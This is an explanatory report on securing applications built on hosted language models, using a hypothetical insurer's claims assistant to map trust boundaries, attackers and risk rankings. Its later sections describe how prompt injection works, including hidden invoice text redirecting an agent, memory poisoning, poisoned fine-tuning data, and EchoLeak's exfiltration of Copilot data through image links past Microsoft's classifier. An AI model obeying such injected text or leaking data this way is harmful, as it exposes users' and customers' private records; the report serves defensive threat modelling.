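# Securing a Hosted Language Model: Trust Boundaries, Prompt Input, Fine-Tuning and API Connections

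## What a hosted language model is and who controls each part

A hosted language model runs on a provider's machines, and other organisations use it over a network. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training such a model takes specialised chips, data and engineers that few organisations have, and running a large one takes many of the same resources, so most businesses rent access. The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a cloud company like Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps the weights and sells access through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to send requests to another. The customer is the organisation that builds an application on the hosted model and is responsible for its use.

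Securing such an application involves much more than securing the model. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences. It treats the user interface, the APIs, the databases and the software that processes input and output as parts of one system, any of which can contain the weakness an attacker exploits. Some of these parts belong to the customer and some to the provider, and the customer can defend only the parts it controls.

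### One request, from question to reply

A hypothetical insurer runs a claims assistant that handles 20,000 requests a day. A claimant with a burst pipe uploads a plumber's invoice on the insurer's website, asks whether the claim has gone through, and requests an email listing what is still missing.

The insurer's application adds other text to the question to form a context, which is everything the model reads for one answer. The context begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might tell the assistant to discuss only the claimant's own claim and never promise a payment. The question, the text of the invoice, any earlier messages and descriptions of the available tools follow. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word. Providers bill by the token, so a forty-page survey costs the insurer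 more to process than a one-page invoice.

The application passes the context to a gateway, which is software that forwards requests from applications to providers, holds keys, and applies limits and filters. The insurer runs this gateway itself. The gateway attaches the API key, a secret string that identifies the insurer's account, and sends the request to the provider.

The provider's interface checks the key, and the serving software runs the request alongside other customers' requests. The model that answers is slightly different from the one other customers use. Some months earlier, the insurer uploaded 8,000 past letters, and the provider trained the model further on them so that its replies would sound like the insurer's own. This further training is called fine-tuning. The insurer chose the examples but never received the altered weights, which stay with the provider.

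The model first returns a tool call, a request that software perform an action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The tool call is structured text that names an operation and its inputs, in this case opening a claim record with a certain number. The insurer's software then either refuses or opens the record through a connector, a standing link that lets the application read or change data in another service. As Anthropic describes it, the application returns the result in a new message, and the model continues from there. Here the model produces another tool call, to send an email with a given address and text. The application sends the email and reports back, and the model writes the line that appears on the claimant's screen.

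One question has now run the model three times and caused two actions in the insurer's systems. The insurer's own code carried out both actions, with the insurer's permissions. Anthropic calls tools that run in the customer's application "client tools". Its "server tools", such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's machines, and the customer normally sees only their results. An insurer that switched on the provider's web search would move part of the work, and part of the control, to the provider.

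### The five layers

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a hosted service into five layers, and the claimant's request passed through all of them.

- **Model supply** covers the training data, the base model, the further training that shapes its behaviour, and the customer-specific versions that come out of fine-tuning.
- **Serving software** schedules requests, processes tokens from many customers together on shared chips, and stores intermediate results so that it need not recompute the opening of a prompt it has already seen.
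- **The interface** authenticates callers, enforces rate limits and content rules, returns the model's tokens, and counts them for the bill. Zhou and colleagues call it the customer's only window onto what the provider served and charged for.
- **Assembly of the context** is the application's work: joining system prompt, user input, documents, memory and tool results, and running the loop in which one tool call leads to the next.
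- **Output** is the answer on the screen, the email, the changed record, and whatever text travels on from there.

With a public API, the provider handles the model supply, the serving software and the interface, and the developer assembles the context. Zhou and colleagues don't assign the output to anyone, but it is probably best assigned to whoever can still stop it. For example, an insurer decides whether to email the model's draft to a claimant without a person reading it first, but can't stop the email once it has reached the claimant's inbox.

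A dedicated deployment changes the lower layers by running the weights in an environment that the customer controls or audits. Zhou and colleagues describe this arrangement as common in finance, healthcare and government. Dedicated deployments vary widely. The provider may still run everything on machines reserved for one customer, or the customer may run the serving software on its own hardware. In the second case, the model is no longer really hosted, and the customer is responsible for the physical security of the servers.

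In the third arrangement, a reseller or a company that runs a gateway as a service takes the customer's requests and passes them to an upstream provider. This intermediary can read everything that passes through it, and it tells the customer which model is answering. Zhou and colleagues point out that the customer cannot verify that claim without some extra mechanism. The insurer's gateway is different because the insurer runs it, so no new party sees the traffic.

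| Layer | Public API | Dedicated deployment | Reseller or another firm's gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supply | Provider; the customer supplies any fine-tuning examples | Provider makes the model; the customer may audit or hold the running copy | Upstream provider, on the middle firm's word |
| Serving software | Provider, shared among customers | Provider under the customer's audit, or the customer | Upstream provider, or the middle firm if it runs the model itself |
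| Interface | Provider | Whoever runs the machines | Middle firm, in front of the upstream provider's interface |
| Assembly of the context | Customer | Customer | Customer, though the middle firm can read or alter what passes |
| Output | Customer, except for tools that run on the provider's side | Customer | Customer, after the middle firm has relayed it |

Zhou and colleagues assign layers to parties only for the public API. The entries in the two right-hand columns are inferred from their descriptions of the other forms, and a contract can change any of these entries.

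Some cloud marketplaces may run the models they offer rather than resell access to them. On Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several makers, AWS receives each model from its maker and copies the maker's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the makers can't access those accounts, so they can't see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers. Here AWS is the provider, and the model's maker is its supplier. A customer whose lawyers want to know who sees claimants' medical letters should therefore ask which company runs the model, since it is not always the one whose name the model carries.

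The division also limits which defences a customer can add. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences from the research literature and found 20 that a customer or its developers could deploy alone, without changes to the API. The other 30, including every cryptographic or hardware-based protection, need the provider to change the model or the serving software. These counts cover published research, so they don't measure what is on the market. Still, a customer that doubts its provider cannot settle the doubt with defences of its own and has to find a provider willing to let others check its work.

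### Why the customer's side is mostly nonphysical

With a public API, the provider is mainly responsible for physical security, such as preventing someone from stealing a server, tampering with a chip or walking into a data centre. The customer can't see such incidents and has to rely on audit reports instead. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement (a newer one took effect in January 2026) entitles a customer to a copy of the latest independent audit reports, on written request and at most once a year. OpenAI lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report among its accreditations. For this type of report, an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over some past period, so it is useful but gives little evidence about whether they work today.

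The customer controls the prompts its application assembles, the files it uploads for fine-tuning, its credentials, and the connections from the model to its other systems. An attacker can reach these too, because a doctored invoice, a planted training letter or a leaked key passes through the same interfaces as legitimate traffic. Together with the interfaces' outputs, they make up most of the customer's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can put something into a system or take something out. Zhou and colleagues mark five trust boundaries across the layers, where data or commands pass between parties that should not fully trust each other. Most of the security measures available to the customer apply at these boundaries.

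The heading needs the word "mostly" because a break-in at the provider could still expose the insurer's prompts. The insurer's best protection against that is to send less data. The insurer also has its own hardware to secure. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* lists laptops, phones and other endpoints among the things a customer must secure whichever cloud service it buys, and a developer's laptop may well have the API key on it.

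### Which duties fall to the customer

Cloud companies publish their division of security work under the name "shared responsibility". For AI services, Microsoft keeps a short list for the provider: the physical infrastructure and the environment that hosts the model, the running of the computing service, and safety controls at platform level such as content filters. The customer's list is longer. For the insurer it would come to something like this:

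- **Data.** Decide which claim files the assistant may read at all, and set access controls on them.
- **Identity and access.** Decide who may use the assistant and what each person may do with it.
- **Configuration.** Choose which connectors are on, how the application logs outputs, and how long it keeps them.
- **Risks peculiar to AI.** Address prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, through input checks, access controls and monitoring.
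- **Use.** Train staff and write rules for acceptable use.

How much the customer has to secure depends on what it bought. Microsoft distinguishes between the AI platform, the application built on it, and how people use that application. With a finished product, such as one of its Copilot assistants, Microsoft supplies the application too. A customer that builds on the platform, as the insurer does, is responsible for the application, including its documents, plugins and connectors. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products because these leave them the least to secure. This advice also helps Microsoft sell Copilot, but the reasoning is sound, because nobody else will test the connectors the insurer writes.

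AWS secures the data centres, the network and Bedrock itself, but its *Prompt injection security* states that preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". AWS compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The cloud company supplies a sound database, and the customer must write code that does not misuse it. The comparison explains who is responsible, but it works less well for what the customer can achieve. Database software lets a programmer keep commands apart from data, whereas current models, as Zhou and colleagues note, have no point at which anything enforces that separation, so the customer can only partly carry out its duty.

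Under the May 2025 agreement with OpenAI, the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through its application. It may not buy, sell or transfer API keys, and it must promptly report unauthorised access. It pays for usage as OpenAI calculates it and has thirty days from the invoice date to dispute a bill. The customer is also solely responsible for how it uses the model's output and for judging whether that output is accurate enough for the purpose. This fills the gap that Zhou and colleagues leave at the output layer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, users of agentic features in ChatGPT are likewise responsible for the actions those features take and must supervise them in proportion to the risk.

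Responsibility for handling incidents is also split. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in the Bedrock service and the customer responsible for incidents on its own side. Google Cloud expects customers to monitor their own applications and report incidents to Google as necessary. If the claims assistant emails one claimant's medical report to another, the provider's systems may all have worked correctly, and the insurer is responsible for noticing the mistake.

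## Drawing the trust boundaries and ranking the exposures

An insurer that knows its duties still has to work out where an attacker could get in and which of those places to defend first. Security engineers call this threat modelling. For a system like the claims assistant, it takes six steps, ideally with the people who built the application and the people who own its data working together.

1. **List the parties.** Zhou and colleagues name five for a hosted model: the provider, the developer, the end user, the outside sources whose text ends up in the context, and intermediaries such as resellers. The provider's own suppliers are a sixth, indirect party. A customer should add the firms behind its connectors. It should also separate the staff who can change the system prompt, the training examples or the gateway from those who can't.
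2. **Draw the data flows.** Each arrow on the diagram needs three notes: what it carries, who wrote that content, and whose permissions it travels with. People tend to forget the slow flows, such as an occasional upload of training letters, the logs and the bill.
3. **Mark each place where trust changes.** An arrow gets a mark if someone with less authority than the receiver assumes could have written what it carries. It also gets one if the sender loses control over what happens to the data.
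4. **Name who could cross.** "A repairer who writes the invoice that a claimant uploads" is more useful here than "hackers", because it pins down what access the attacker has and lacks.
5. **State the worst result.** Assume that the crossing works and that nothing further along stops it.
6. **Assign an owner.** This should be a person or team with the power to change that part of the system. Where the provider controls the part, the owner is whoever manages the contract and can ask for evidence.

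### The five boundaries

Most of the marks will fall on the five trust boundaries that Zhou and colleagues place in a hosted service.

- **Client and interface.** A user or developer meets the provider's API here. Prompts go in and tokens come out, along with less obvious information such as response times and, on some interfaces, the probability the model gave to each token.
- **Tenant and tenant.** Customers whose requests run on the same chips can affect one another. One customer's request may change how long another's takes.
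- **Developer, user and third-party text within the context.** These three kinds of text have descending authority. A claimant who talks the assistant out of its system prompt crosses the line between developer and user. An instruction hidden in a plumber's invoice crosses the line between text the model should obey and text it should only read.
- **Customer and provider.** The customer hands over its data. In return it gets an answer and two claims that it can't easily check, about which model ran and how many tokens it used.
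- **Provider and its suppliers.** The provider takes training text, model files and software libraries from other organisations.

Nothing in current models enforces the boundary within the context. Software can enforce the other boundaries. For example, the provider's interface rejects a request with the wrong key, regardless of its text. Within the context, the application can label the system prompt, the question and the invoice, but the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence. The model computes each new token from the whole sequence, and no step in that computation checks who wrote a passage and prevents the model from following instructions in it.

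Providers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over tool results. This makes a model less likely to follow instructions in an invoice, but it is a learned tendency, and the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that has to apply it. A firm check therefore has to be outside the model, for instance in the code that decides whether to carry out a tool call.

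That code should be marked separately on the diagram. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) treats the link between a model and its tools as an additional trust boundary, since the model's plans pass to other systems and their responses influence what it does next. The paper also describes "trust inheritance", in which one component accepts another's output without checking it. In the claims assistant, text-recognition software might read a scanned invoice, the model might turn a line of it into a request to send an email, and the email code might comply because the request came from the assistant. No component has checked whether the instruction originated with the insurer, the claimant or the invoice. Schwarz is an independent researcher who tested models available in the late summer of 2025, so the measured rates are probably more dated than the structural argument.

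### Six kinds of attacker

Zhou and colleagues sort adversaries by the access they have and the boundaries they can cross.

| Adversary | Access | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Sends text to the model and reads what comes back | Client and interface; within the context |
| Customisation user | Uploads fine-tuning data through the provider's interface | Client and interface |
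| Content injector | Controls a document, web page, email or tool result that the model reads | Within the context |
| Side-channel observer | Sees no content, but times responses on shared chips or watches encrypted traffic | Tenant and tenant; client and interface |
| Provider or intermediary | Sees all prompts, outputs and serving settings, but nothing that stays on the customer's machines | Customer and provider |
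| Supply-chain attacker | Controls training data, model files or the code that loads them | Provider and its suppliers |

The classes aren't listed in order of strength, and one person can belong to several. A claimant who types a question and uploads a doctored invoice is both a query-only user and a content injector. Someone who steals the insurer's API key is a query-only user, and the insurer pays for their queries.

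The scheme fits the insurer's fine-tuning less well. Its typical customisation user is a customer who wants to remove the provider's safety training or implant a behaviour. The insurer has more reason to worry about somebody else, such as an employee with access to the letter archive, slipping in a poisoned example (one planted to give the model behaviour its owner does not want) before the insurer uploads the training set in good faith. That crossing happens inside the insurer, where none of the scheme's five boundaries lies, so the insurer's own table needs a row for the archive as well as one for the connectors.

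| Where trust changes | Who could cross | Worst result | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's question enters the context | A claimant, or someone using a claimant's login | The assistant promises a payment, reveals its instructions, or runs up costs on very long requests | Application team |
| Uploaded document enters the context | Anyone who wrote or altered the document, such as a dishonest repairer | Hidden text steers the assistant towards other people's claims | Application team |
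| Tool call reaches claim records or email | Whoever has steered the model, or nobody if the model errs by itself | A stranger receives a claimant's medical report | Claims-systems team |
| Past letters enter the fine-tuning set | An employee or intruder who can edit the archive | The tuned model misbehaves on a cue that only the attacker knows | Data team |
| Gateway calls the provider's interface | Anyone with a leaked API key | A large bill, and misuse under the insurer's name | Platform team |
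| Requests share chips with other customers' requests | Another customer who measures response times | Parts of prompts leak | Provider; the security lead asks for evidence |
| Data and payment go to the provider | The provider's staff, an intruder there, or a reseller if the insurer adds one | Claimants' data leak, or a cheaper model answers at the full price | Supplier manager |
| Provider takes in outside data and software | Someone who tampers with either | The base model has a hidden behaviour that the insurer never sees | Provider; the supplier manager asks for evidence |

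A real attack may combine several rows of the table. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a document-searching application attacked at four of the five boundaries. A web page plants instructions in the context, and the application sends that context to the attacker's server. Another customer recovers the system prompt by timing the shared cache, and an intermediary swaps in a cheaper model and overcounts the tokens. In the claims assistant, a shorter chain could run from the uploaded invoice to the claim records to an outgoing email. Once the table is full, it therefore helps to ask, for each row, which other rows a successful attack there would open. Published evidence is of limited use here, because only 7 of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed span more than one layer of the service, and none tests how defences in different layers work together.

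### What researchers have studied

Eight rows are too many to tackle at once, and the amount of research on each is a poor guide to which should come first. Zhou and colleagues coded 52 attack studies, 18 measurements or benchmarks and 50 defences, published between 2020 and 2026. Of these 120 studies, 53 (44.2%) concern the model's behaviour, meaning whether it keeps to the provider's policy and ranks its instructions correctly. Forty-six concern the confidentiality of users' data and 25 that of the model or application, with some studies counted under more than one heading. Only 16 cover the remaining goals: that the customer gets the model and bill it contracted for, that the service stays available at a bounded cost, and that someone can later trace and audit what happened. None of the 50 defences addresses cost or availability.

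The 20 defences that a customer can deploy alone also leave gaps in the insurer's table. Zhou and colleagues code seven of them as targeting query-only users, seven as targeting content injectors, and six as targeting the provider or an intermediary. None targets attackers who use fine-tuning, side channels or the supply chain. An attacker with fine-tuning access appears in only 3 of the 120 studies. Two of those studies present attacks, and the third presents a defence that the provider would have to build into its own training.

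The evidence for the defences is also weaker than the evidence for the attacks. Among the attack and measurement studies, 64.3% included a service in commercial use, compared with 30% of the defence studies. Most of the other defences were tested only on models the researchers controlled, so nobody knows whether they would work as well on the API an insurer rents.

The sample's limits affect some of these figures more than others. Zhou and colleagues searched up to June 2026 and prioritised well-known conferences. They found 55 studies from 2024 but only 28 from 2025, which they attribute to slow indexing and to newer papers having fewer citations. Because the literature on model behaviour is so large, they included only representative studies of it, while aiming for full coverage of the other goals. Behaviour's true share is therefore probably higher than 44.2%. Attacks through fine-tuning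 fall under behaviour, so the fine-tuning count of three may result as much from this selection as from any neglect by researchers.

One author coded every study, and a second independently coded a random 30. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was lowest on whether a defence had faced an adaptive attack and whether a customer could deploy it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and revised until it works or its budget runs out. A different team might not arrive at exactly 20. A more basic limitation is that a count of papers measures what researchers chose to work on, while an insurer wants to know what goes wrong in practice.

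### What practitioners fear and what the incidents contain

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, has made the best-known attempt to combine expert opinion with incident data. In August it released its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, which covers large language models (OWASP, 2026). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a software-security company that quotes the document directly, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

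| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Where it arises in the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Questions and uploaded documents |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Claim records, emails, training letters |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency: more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | Connectors to records and email |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Base model, gateway software, connectors |
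| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | The 8,000 letters; the provider's own training data |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption: uncontrolled use that blocks the service or runs up costs | API key, long files, repeated tool calls |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong answer about a claim, or an action based on one |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure, formerly system prompt leakage | System prompt and tool descriptions |
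| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the numerical indexes used to search documents | None, unless the insurer adds such an index |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling: other software trusts the model's output unchecked | The web page and emails that display answers |

Prompt injection tops the list because of the practitioners' vote. It would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Practitioners placed misinformation near the bottom, although it came near the top of the incident record. The incident data had a weight of one-quarter, so it could adjust the order but not overturn it. ReversingLabs, another software-security company, reports that the project's leaders defended this weighting by arguing that one noisy year of data should not override the collective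 judgement of practitioners.

OWASP attributes the gap for prompt injection to defence. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it argues in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. On this view, the count is low because of teams' defensive work and would rise if they relaxed it.

That could be true, but a low count is also what one would see if the threat were overrated. Prompt injection is the oldest and most famous weakness specific to language models, and a vote among people who work on it may partly reflect how much attention it gets. If it were as easy and profitable as its first-place ranking suggests, one might expect many clear cases among thousands of classified incidents, so perhaps most attackers have found simpler ways to make money.

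OWASP's explanation that defences keep the count low fits the evidence badly, at least if "defence" means teaching a model or a filter to recognise an attack. Zhou and colleagues cite a test by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of the eight defences tested against injection hidden in content more than half the time. Nasr and colleagues beat all twelve defences they tested against injection and attempts to make models break their own rules. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

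These results also weaken the "overrated" view, because they show that a determined attacker can exploit the weakness. A narrower version of OWASP's explanation may still hold. Injections might succeed fairly often but do little harm because teams have limited what the model can access.

How incidents enter a database probably matters too. OWASP drew its records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs. Vulnerability databases mostly collect flaws in named products that someone noticed and reported. An injection against one insurer's private assistant might leave only a misdirected email, which the insurer could take for an ordinary mistake. Incident reports also tend to describe effects rather than causes such as prompt injection. If an injection in an invoice led the assistant to email out a medical report, a classifier could reasonably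 file the case under sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency.

The vote and the incidents agree best on those two risks, disclosure and excessive agency. Invicti reports full agreement on disclosure. In a September press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, points to excessive agency. This pattern is what one would expect if some injections were classified under other headings, though it doesn't prove that they are.

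Settling the dispute would require knowing how many injection attempts were made and what share succeeded, and neither a vote nor a list of reported incidents provides those figures. It is plausible to call injection "overrated" based on how often it has caused recorded harm up to 2026. The term is much less apt for the risk to an assistant that reads strangers' documents and can send email, since many of the systems involved in the older incidents could do neither.

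### An order for the claims assistant

The insurer can decide where to start without resolving this. The uploaded document and the tool call come first, as a pair. Anyone who can send a claimant a bill can put text in front of the model, nothing inside the model reliably stops that text from acting as an instruction, and the result could be a stranger reading medical records. Even if only one request in 100,000 carried hostile text, an assistant that handles 20,000 requests a day would receive one about every five days. Limiting which records the assistant can open and where it can send email would contain the damage, whether an attacker caused it or the model picked the wrong address. So even a manager who thinks prompt injection is overrated should start here, because of the incidents under excessive agency and misinformation.

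Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with this emphasis. He told ReversingLabs that restricting a system's agency also restricts its ability to find and fix its own security gaps. That may be a fair worry for systems that maintain themselves, but it matters little for one that only needs to look up a claim and write to the person who made it.

The API key ranks next. Misusing a leaked key takes no skill with language models, and the costs can mount quickly. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including retries after failures. A limit on the number of requests would leave much of that spending unchecked. Researchers have published little on defending against this misuse, but the remedies are mostly ordinary, such as capping spending and replacing keys promptly, so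 the insurer can act soon and cheaply.

The training letters rank third. Far fewer people can alter the archive than can upload an invoice, but a poisoned example would affect the tuned model until someone found the example and trained a replacement model.

The rows that the provider controls come last because the insurer can do least about them, even though a breach there could expose every claimant at once. The insurer can send less data, ask for evidence, and run some checks on which model is answering.

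This ranking applies only to the assistant's current setup. If the insurer turned on the provider's web search, for example, anyone who can publish a web page would belong with the repairers in the table's second row.

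## How untrusted text takes control of a model

Instructions in a repairer's invoice can redirect the claims assistant because the model receives the invoice and the system prompt as one sequence of tokens. Labelling each part doesn't stop the model from following the invoice's instructions.

### Labels influence the model without binding it

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much the labels affect a model's internal processing. The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in five labels: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's reply, and tool output. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to predict which label a passage had. Because the words were identical under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

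Next they applied the probe to user messages from 200 real conversations, which they had relabelled as tool output. An instruction in a web page or an invoice reaches a model in the same form, sounding like a user but labelled as a tool. The probe still registered the messages mostly as user text. Its average score for "user" stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, and its score for "tool" never passed 20%. In one model the relabelling lowered the user score from 99.7% to 87.6%, so the label had some effect, but much less than the way the text sounded.

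This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages containing a hidden command to send out a private file, and varied only the wording around the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when it registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The wording might have influenced the model in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that confusion about roles is the whole cause. In a separate test that gives more direct evidence, the researchers reworded planted text so that it kept its argument but no longer imitated a trusted role, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

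Probing requires access to a model's internals, so the four models probed all had public weights. The largest hosted models may separate roles better, but in chat tests, text that imitated a trusted role still succeeded 17–52% of the time against three versions of GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

One finding was that tokens registered less as system text the further they came into a long system prompt, and inserting extra system labels made no difference. A rule on the fifth page of the insurer's instructions may therefore carry less weight than one on the first.

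Ye and colleagues also suggest why models with near-perfect scores on fixed tests fail against adaptive attacks. A model might refuse an injected command because it identifies the command as tool output, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. Only the first kind of refusal would carry over to new wording. The researchers conclude that current models rely mostly on resemblance.

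### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the claim with number ___". The database works out what the command does before it handles anything the claimant typed. It then uses the typed text only as a value to fill the gap. If someone types a command to delete every claim, the database looks for a claim whose number matches that text and finds none.

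A prompt has no such gap, even if the insurer places the invoice between markers and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. For this reason, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, since it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix.

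He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing its own. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy. If they can't repair a language model, they have to assume that an injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the claims assistant, that means opening any record the connector can reach and emailing it anywhere the email tool allows.

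*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports broad agreement in the field that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. OpenAI and the NCSC have both said the same publicly. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal measure of how well a model separates the two, and found that every model tested scored poorly. Changing the prompt or fine-tuning the models either helped little or made them less useful, though the models tested are now old.

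A separation may still be possible. David C writes only of a "good chance" that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem, and Ye and colleagues treat cleaner internal boundaries as an open research question. But the provider would have to make any such change, so the insurer should build its application as though the boundary doesn't exist.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

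People often use these terms interchangeably, although the attacker and the target differ.

| Kind | Attacker | Target | Example in the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user | The customer, whose instructions the text overrides | A claimant talks the assistant into promising a payment |
| Indirect injection | Someone who controls content the model reads | The user, the customer, or both | Hidden text in a repairer's invoice makes the assistant open other people's claims |
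| Jailbreaking | Usually the user | The provider, whose safety training the text defeats | A claimant gets the assistant to explain how to make a weapon |

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, obtaining something the provider trained the model to refuse, and prompt injection by its method, overriding the instructions of an application or its user. An invoice could contain text that does both. But a claimant who extracts the system prompt has used prompt injection without a jailbreak, because this breaks only the insurer's rules, and someone who jailbreaks a model with no system prompt has not used prompt injection. An insurer that tests its assistant only with requests for weapons and drugs therefore learns little about whether an invoice can redirect it.

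Direct injection came first, and the term dates from 2022, when attackers usually wanted to make an application perform a different task or reveal its hidden instructions. The indirect form followed in 2023, when Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its system rules. This made attacks possible for many more people, because an attacker no longer needed an account or any contact with the application and only had to write something it would later read.

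### The entrances to list

A customer needs a list of every place where text can enter the context.

| Entrance | Who can write there | What people tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chat field | The user, or someone using the user's login | Passages the user pastes from elsewhere |
| URL parameters | Anyone who gets a user to click a link | Some assistants take the question from the link's address |
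| Uploaded files | Whoever wrote or altered the file | Comments, metadata, and white text on a white page |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Messages the assistant reads while searching for something else |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment there | Text in the page's code that a browser doesn't display |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to the collection or edit it | Internal notes that staff copied from outside emails |
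| Tool results | Whoever filled in the fields the tool returns | Descriptions that an outside tool supplies of itself |
| Images | Whoever made the picture | Writing inside a photograph or scan |
| Stored memory | Whoever wrote anything the assistant later saved | Notes with no record of their source |

The insurer should decide whether to trust a field in a claim record by who wrote it, not by which system delivers it. The record comes from the insurer's own database, but its "description of damage" field holds whatever a claimant typed into a web form months ago.

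The provider documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise apply the same principle. Under them, tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files and automatically saved memory have no authority. Text quoted inside a user's message has none either, but this is hard to apply in practice because, when a claimant pastes a repairer's email into the chat, the application will normally label the whole message as the user's.

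### How memory makes an injection outlast its session

An injection usually loses its effect when the session ends, because the next context doesn't include the invoice that contained it. It can outlast the session if the assistant saves notes and adds them to later contexts. Suppose a planted passage leads the assistant to save a note that a certain repairer's work needs no inspection. Weeks later, a different claimant mentions the same repairer, and the application retrieves the note. The model then reads it as background knowledge. The note no longer looks like an attack because it makes a false claim instead of giving a command, and deleting the invoice wouldn't remove it.

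In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated memory poisoning by showing that hidden instructions in a document could plant false entries in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini assistant. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed the user's involvement and Gemini notified users of changes to its memory. A notification helps if the user reads it and recognises the entry as false, which is less likely when the assistant serves thousands of claimants and no single person owns its memory.

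Injections can also persist outside a memory feature. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, warns in a report covered by Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* that they can be stored in databases, cloud storage and inboxes that other applications read. In one of its examples, a demonstration called Morris II, a malicious email entered an email assistant's document store. The assistant then wrote further emails containing the same malicious text along with sensitive information. If the insurer allowed its assistant to write summaries into claim records, those records could spread an injection in a similar way.

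There is little evidence of real memory attacks. According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, most demonstrations so far have come from researchers. Most of the people the article quotes work for companies that sell security, but their practical advice is sensible. David Kasabji of the technology company Conscia recommends recording where and when each memory originated, and letting unverified memories expire. He also points out that testing an assistant in a single session shows little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory.

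### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal data by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Ravia (2025) describes the four parts of the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

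- **Entry.** The email sat in the employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover. Copilot then retrieved it alongside internal documents. Aim Labs made this likelier by covering many everyday office subjects in one long message.
- **Instruction.** The text read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Microsoft's injection classifier, a filter that should have blocked such messages, let it through.
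- **Access.** Copilot could read what the employee could read. The email asked for the most sensitive information in the context, which could include earlier chat messages and internal files.
- **Exit.** Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen data. Browsers fetch images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the data out.

Microsoft had two controls to stop data leaving by that route. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in one particular format. The web page could load images only from approved domains, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch an outside address on request. The email also led Copilot to omit the email from its listed sources, so an employee would have seen at most a broken image.

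Each control worked against the cases its designers had anticipated. No control had to fail for Copilot to access the employee's files and email, because it was supposed to read both.

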